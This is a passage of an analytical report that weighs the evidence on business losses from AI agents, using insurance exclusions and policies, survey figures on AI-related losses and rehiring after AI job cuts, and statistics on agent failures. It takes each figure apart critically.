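Sums claimed in court can overstate losses. Rosanes, in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, mentions a lawsuit in which the solar installer Wolf River Electric seeks at least $110 million from Google over false statements in AI-written search summaries. That figure is the company's demand, not a court award, and the case involves AI-written text rather than an agent carrying out a task.

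### What insurers have excluded

General liability insurance pays when a business is liable for injuring someone, damaging property or committing certain other wrongs, such as libel, which policies call "personal and advertising injury". In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many insurers use, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* describes them:

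- CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury.
- CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from separate policies for products and completed work.

Verisk defines generative AI as a system that learns from data and can create content or responses, which would include the models in office agents. However, the exclusions have a limited effect on office work. When an agent pays the wrong supplier, for example, nobody is hurt and no property is damaged, so the loss falls outside these categories with or without an exclusion. The forms also don't apply to other kinds of insurance, such as cyber and professional liability policies.

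Some insurers have gone further, such as Berkley, whose "absolute" exclusion applies to any actual or alleged use of AI by anyone. Rosanes also cites research by the broker Willis that during 2025 professional liability insurers moved from not mentioning AI to either addressing it explicitly or excluding it altogether. This matters more for companies with agents, because professional liability insurance can cover a client's purely financial loss.

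Other existing policies also have gaps. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026) summarises a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, MIT and the insurance start-up Testudo. The report found that cyber policies typically don't cover financial losses from an AI system's false output, and that technology errors-and-omissions policies suit companies that supply AI tools more than those that use them. Suppliers' contracts usually limit their liability to 12 months of fees. Under such a limit, a company that pays $60,000 a year for an invoice agent could get back from the supplier at most 1.2% of a $5 million loss caused by an irrecoverable payment.

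### What the new AI policies cover

Testudo sells one of the policies meant to fill these gaps. It covers claims by outsiders for financial loss caused by AI errors, and for injury, property damage, defamation, infringement of intellectual property and accidental disclosure of data. Testudo doesn't require lengthy audits, whereas Armilla, another specialist, requires repeated assessments of the model's quality. Munich Re's aiSure offers warranties on the performance of AI systems, including those that companies use internally.

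An agent's mistake can cause a loss to an outsider or to the company itself. If an invoice agent sends a customer's confidential prices to a competitor, the customer may have a claim that Testudo's policy covers. If the agent pays a supplier twice and the company can't get the money back, the loss is the company's own and no outsider has a claim. Knight's $460 million loss was also its own. A performance warranty might help with some of these losses, but only if the agent fell short of the performance promised in the policy.

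### Whether an exclusion means that agents are dangerous

Insurers sometimes exclude a risk because they can't yet price it, so the AI exclusions don't necessarily show that they expect large losses. In Insurance News' *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks*, the lawyer Darryl Smith describes Verisk's forms as a way to define, price and manage AI risks, and expects the 2026 renewals to give the first real indication of how many insurers use them. The broker Gallagher says the forms have begun to appear in policies. Testudo's co-founder, whose company gains customers when insurers adopt them, predicted that 95% would do so immediately.

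Insurers also have a reason to avoid covering agents even when the average risk is acceptable, because one flaw could cause losses for many customers at once. Suppose 10,000 customers each have a 1% chance of losing $100,000 in a year. The insurer expects to pay $10 million, and if the losses are independent, the total will almost always fall between $7 million and $13 million. Now suppose all 10,000 use the same model, and each year there is a 1% chance that a flaw in it causes every customer to lose $100,000. The expected payment is still $10 million, but in about one year out of a hundred the insurer would owe $1 billion. It might well refuse to cover the second group, even though each customer's risk is the same.

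Gallagher Re's report raises this concern because many companies depend on a few models. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, which caused over $40 billion in insured losses, insurers restricted terrorism cover until governments agreed to share the risk. An exclusion is therefore weak evidence about how often one company's agent will fail. The existence of AI policies doesn't show that agents are safe either, since an insurer can cover a high risk if the premium is high enough.

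### What insurers' figures say about losses

In a 2026 Gallagher survey that Rosanes cites, one in five insurance professionals said their clients had already suffered losses linked to AI. The share of companies with such a loss could be much lower, because one professional may serve many companies. If each professional serves 100 companies and hears about every loss, a fifth of professionals would report one even if only 0.22% of companies, about one in 450, had suffered a loss. If each serves ten, the figure is 2.2%. Losses "linked to AI" can also include crimes such as the fraud at the engineering firm Arup, where deepfake video calls persuaded a human employee, not an AI agent, to send criminals about $25 million.

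A separate Gallagher survey of 1,250 companies found that 57% considered AI errors and misinformation a key risk, but that measures concern, not loss.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), estimates that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may lie in conventional policies that neither include nor exclude them, and warns that a severe event could cause around $100 billion in direct losses. Rosanes describes the latter as a scenario, not a forecast. AIUC certifies and insures agents, so it benefits if companies and insurers take the scenario seriously, though researchers from universities and established insurers helped write the report.

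Gallagher Re counted more than 700 US cases related to generative AI between 2020 and 2025, with filings rising 137% in the last year. These figures cover filings rather than paid claims, and patent and copyright disputes alone make up 23% of the cases. A company can't use the increase to estimate its losses from an agent that processes invoices, especially since use of AI grew over the same period.

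Claims data could fill much of this gap if they included the number of policies, the type of work each agent did and the amounts paid. Rosanes's and Risk & Insurance's accounts of the AIUC and Gallagher reports contain no such figures. Even good claims data would omit losses below the deductible, which probably include most ordinary errors.

Until it has such data, a company can get a rough idea from the price of insurance. If an insurer charges $40,000 a year for $5 million of cover and expects to make a profit, it must think the chance of paying the full amount is below 0.8% a year. This is one insurer's judgement and applies only to the losses the policy covers, but the insurer loses money if its estimate is too low.

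## Surveys of companies and managers

Because insurers have published so little claims data, most of the quoted figures on AI failures come from surveys of executives and managers. These surveys reach companies that never appear in court records or incident catalogues. But respondents mostly answer from memory, and the firms that pay for the surveys usually sell something the results make seem necessary.

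### EY's 99%

In the summer of 2025, the accounting and consulting firm EY (2025) ran an anonymous online survey of 975 senior executives in 21 countries. All had some responsibility for AI at an organisation with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. Of these organisations, 99% reported financial losses from "AI-related risks" and 64% reported losses above $1 million. EY "conservatively estimated" the average loss at $4.4 million.

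EY counted losses from a much wider range of risks than AI's mistakes, so its survey does not show that almost every large company has lost money through such mistakes. The most common risks were non-compliance with AI regulations (57%), harm to sustainability goals (55%) and biased outputs (53%). A company can break a disclosure rule even if its chatbot answers every question correctly, and it can miss a target for electricity use because its AI does a lot of useful work. Biased outputs are errors, but they can come from a tool that only advises a person.

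EY also asked about hallucinations and misinformation, which are closer to the mistakes an invoice agent makes. In EY's *How can responsible AI bridge the gap between investment and impact?*, 63% of Singapore respondents reported this problem, which EY calls notably higher than the global rate. The global rate can't be above 53%, or it would be among the three most common risks. The $4.4 million average combines all the risks, so the cost of wrong output alone can't be estimated from it.

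The average is also a poor guide to what a typical company lost. If 5% of the companies had lost $50 million each, they would account for $2.5 million of the $4.4 million. Even for the smallest companies in the survey, the average loss is less than half a per cent of annual revenue. 79% of respondents said AI had improved efficiency and productivity, and 48% reported cost savings. A loss by itself doesn't show that a company has over-automated, because a company that loses $4.4 million might also save $20 million.

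The national figures are weaker still. EY (2025) announced that all the Singapore organisations in its survey had suffered losses, but it surveyed only 30 there. Even if one in twenty large companies in Singapore had lost nothing, there would be about a one in five chance that 30 picked at random would all report losses.

EY sells advice on AI governance and launched its own AI risk-management products in June 2025. Part of its argument that governance pays is that companies that lost more than $10 million had on average 4.5 of ten correct controls in place, while those that lost $1 million or less had 6.4. The controls may well help, but a company that rushes into AI could easily have both fewer controls and more AI to lose money on.

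### Roles cut for AI and then restored

In 2026 the staffing firm Robert Half surveyed about 2,000 hiring managers in the US, and reports disagree about its best-known result, the 32% who rehired for a job they had cut because of AI. IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire as 32% of Bosses Rehire Roles* gives this figure both as a share of the managers who had cut a job because of AI and as a share of all managers surveyed.

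Robert Half's press release, *Is the UK set for a wave of AI correction recruitment?*, supports the first version, applying the 32% to managers "who eliminated a role primarily because of AI". The firm's operational president gave the same base in WPXI's *Companies that eliminated positions because of AI now looking to rehire employees* (2026). The firm itself may have started the confusion, though, because Robert Half's *The AI hiring paradox* says loosely that "3 in 10 employers" eliminated positions and later restored them.

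Robert Half's release doesn't give the number of managers who had cut a role, but a 2025 survey by the workforce-planning company Orgvue allows a rough estimate. According to Canadian HR Reporter's *'AI correction hires' on the rise as Canadian employers reverse course*, 39% of the more than 1,000 business leaders Orgvue surveyed had made job cuts because of AI. If the same share of the managers Robert Half surveyed had cut a role, only about 12% of all those managers would have cut a role and restored it.

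People Matters reports that, among managers who had restored roles, 40% cited organisational knowledge and context that AI lacked, 38% cited a greater need for supervision or quality checks than they had expected, and 35% cited productivity gains that fell short. Managers could give more than one reason.

The answer about supervision is the most relevant to over-automation. These managers seem to have counted the work AI would save but underestimated the work of checking its output. In a separate Robert Half survey of 1,005 Canadian workers, respondents said that when they use generative AI for a task, they spend 33% of their time on it checking and refining the result. Suppose a report takes three hours by hand and an hour and a half with AI, including half an hour of checking. A manager who forgets the checking will expect to save two hours instead of one and a half, and may cut too many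 jobs.

Some of the other reasons don't point to a failure of AI. In the US, 39% of managers cited growing business demand, according to UA.News' *19.1% of US workers asked to return after AI replacement*. In the Canadian version of the survey, 38% cited demand and 37% said their teams had not fully or consistently adopted the AI tools. A company with more customers than last year may have been right both to cut a job and to restore it. But some managers who haven't restored a role may not have noticed the damage yet, since Klarna took more than a year to notice its own.

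Robert Half earns money when companies hire, so it benefits if employers believe they cut too many jobs. Its *Navigating the AI era* page presents the 32% alongside an offer to find staff for employers.

### Why the rehiring percentages differ

Rehiring figures from other surveys sound similar but measure different things. In the table, the Orgvue and SHL figures come from People Matters' *Nearly 1 in 5 workers laid off due to AI*, the Careerminds figure from Tilo (2026), and the Visier figure from Axios' *"Boomerang" hires suggest AI layoffs aren't sticking* (2025).

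| Data from | Base | What happened | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Half | US hiring managers who had cut a role because of AI | Rehired for the same or a similar role | 32% |
| Orgvue, March 2026 | Organisations that had dismissed workers because of AI | Had to rehire staff | 32% |
| Careerminds, February 2026 | Organisations with AI-led layoffs, from a poll of 600 HR professionals | Rehired for at least a quarter of the roles they had cut | 68% |
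| SHL, June to July 2026 | More than 1,000 US workers | Lost a job to AI, then received a request to return | 19% |
| Visier, 2025 | Laid-off staff in the records of 142 companies | Returned to the same employer | 5.3% |

Careerminds' figure is about twice Robert Half's, perhaps because HR professionals see rehiring across a whole organisation, while hiring managers see mainly their own team. Visier's figure comes from personnel records instead of opinions, but it covers people laid off for any reason and excludes roles that a company filled with somebody new. It therefore doesn't contradict the surveys, though it suggests that few laid-off employees are rehired by their old employer.

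SHL's figure is hard to believe as a national estimate. The US has roughly 160 million workers, so 19% would be about 30 million people. The consulting firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which tracks announced layoffs, attributed nearly 55,000 job cuts to AI in 2025 (The Washington Times, 2026) and 121,401 in 2026 by October (UA.News), a total of about 176,000. Challenger misses cuts that companies don't announce or don't blame on AI, but its count is unlikely to be too low by a factor of 170. SHL's respondents may have been unusual, or may have interpreted being "replaced" very broadly.

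Regret is also more common than rehiring. According to Canadian HR Reporter, 55% of the leaders in Orgvue's 2025 survey who had cut jobs because of AI said it was the wrong decision. But TechSpot says they admitted that "wrong decisions about those redundancies were made", which could just mean that they dismissed the wrong people.

Careerminds provides one of the few results about money. The Washington Times reports that one in three employers spent more on restaffing than they had saved from the layoffs, though it is unclear from the wording whether this is a third of all the employers or a third of those that rehired for most of the roles. For those employers, the cuts lost money even before counting any errors the AI made. The figure depends on HR staff's own estimates of the savings and costs.

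The technology research firm Gartner forecasts that by 2027 half of the companies that attributed job cuts to AI will have rehired people for similar work, according to IBTimes UK. The share has already reached half by Careerminds' figures, but is still some way below half by Robert Half's and Orgvue's.

### VentureBeat's fall from 75% to 56%

The technology publication VentureBeat surveys its readers and panel members about how they test agents. It asks whether their companies let agents make certain changes to live systems after automated tests but no human review, or plan to within a year. Among companies with autonomous agents, 75% allowed this or planned to in July 2026, and 56% in August. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) presents the drop as a growing reluctance to let agents act freely.

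The 56% is made up of the 32% that already allow such changes for specific low-risk agents or changes and the 24% that are building towards it. The total can therefore fall because companies postpone their plans, even if none of them restores human checks.

Samples of this size can show a fall of 19 points if they are random. The August survey had 140 respondents, of whom 16% had no autonomous agents, which leaves about 118. If July had $n$ such respondents, the standard error of the fall is

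$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{n} + \frac{0.56 \times 0.44}{118}}$$

If both surveys had 118 respondents, the standard error of the fall would be about 6 percentage points, and the true fall would probably lie between 7 and 31 points. Even with 30 respondents in July, the fall would be slightly larger than sampling error could easily explain. With two samples of 118, a smaller change, such as from 75% to 68%, would be impossible to distinguish from chance.

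But the samples weren't random, because each month a separate group of people chose to take part. Another result suggests that the two groups were quite different. The share using OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31% in July to 59% in August. It is more likely that different kinds of company answered than that so many adopted the tools in a month, and this could also explain some or all of the fall in unreviewed changes.

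Plumb considers one difference between the groups, which is that final decision-makers on AI purchases made up 44% of respondents in July and 53% in August. This can't explain the fall, because decision-makers were more willing to do without human review, so having more of them should have raised the August figure. Among decision-makers alone, the share fell from 88% to 61%. Plumb concludes that there was a shift "within the surveyed organizations", but that goes too far because different people answered each time. VentureBeat would have to question the same companies twice to show that they changed their minds.

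The June survey gives another reason for doubt. In VentureBeat's *Enterprise AI is entering an evaluation gap*, 66% of 157 respondents allowed unreviewed changes or were building towards allowing them. That percentage may include companies without autonomous agents. If the three surveys are nonetheless comparable, the share rose by nine points and then fell by 19 within two months. Companies seldom redesign their release process even once in so short a time. In its notes on the June survey, VentureBeat declined to infer a monthly trend.

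VentureBeat doesn't obviously gain from a rise or a fall, but it gains from interest in the subject because it also runs the VB Transform conference, as it discloses in *Where enterprise AI agent governance hasn't caught up*.

### Job cuts without returns, and cancelled projects

Fortune (2026) reports that 80% of the companies in a Gartner study that had piloted AI or autonomous technology reported workforce reductions, whether or not the technology was generating returns. Companies that cut staff before they know whether the technology works risk over-automating. However, AI may not have caused all of these reductions. A Gartner analyst told IBTimes UK that broader economic conditions had influenced most recent cuts.

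In June 2025 Gartner also predicted that companies would cancel over 40% of their projects to build AI agents by the end of 2027. That deadline is still more than a year away, but people often repeat the forecast as though 40% had already failed. Jitterbit (2026), a seller of automation software whose report cites the forecast, found that the average respondent had 28 agents deployed and expected to have 40 by the end of the year. These figures don't contradict the forecast, since a company can cancel nearly half of its projects and still end up with more agents than before. Checking the forecast would require following a fixed set of projects and counting the cancellations.

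Even a correct forecast would say little about over-automation, because many cancelled projects never take over any real work.

### From common problems to a failure rate

DataRobot, which sells software for building and running agents, surveyed 413 AI practitioners and leaders in highly regulated industries. *The Unmet AI Needs Survey 2026* (2026) reports that 94% of organisations have "Day 2 Ops issues" after deploying agents. Engineers use "Day 2 operations" to mean running a system once it is live, so an issue could be anything from a slow response to a payment sent to the wrong account.

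The survey also found that 72% had exceeded their expected operating budgets, though this percentage doesn't show by how much. It found that 71% said running agents costs more than building them, which is normal for anything a company builds once and uses for years. DataRobot has an obvious interest in these results, and in its finding that only 11% of AI leaders are very satisfied with the agent tools of the large cloud providers, its competitors.

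In VentureBeat's August survey, 61% of respondents whose companies test AI before release said that, within the past year, at least one agent or other AI feature had passed the tests and then caused a failure that affected customers. In June, half said so. These surveys have faults, but they are reasonable evidence that problems with AI in use are common.

They can't show how often a task fails, because a company counts as having had a problem whether it had one or a thousand. If each of a company's $N$ tasks independently has a probability $p$ of failing, the chance of at least one failure is

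$$1-(1-p)^N$$

The share of companies that have had at least one failure doesn't establish how often tasks fail, unless we also know how many tasks the companies gave their agents. If 94% of companies have had a failure and all companies are alike, the failure rate is about 0.9% of tasks at 300 tasks per company, but only about 0.009% at 30,000. A company might need a human check at the higher rate and not at the lower one.

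This share, like the number of public incident reports, can rise while agents improve. If the companies in this example halved their failure rate but gave agents four times as much work, the share would rise from 94% to 99.6%.

A more useful survey would ask each company to look up how many invoices its agent paid last month, how many of those payments were wrong, and what it cost to check them and correct the mistakes. It would ask for the same figures from the last month clerks did the job. Few executives could answer from memory, and some companies would first have to start keeping the records.
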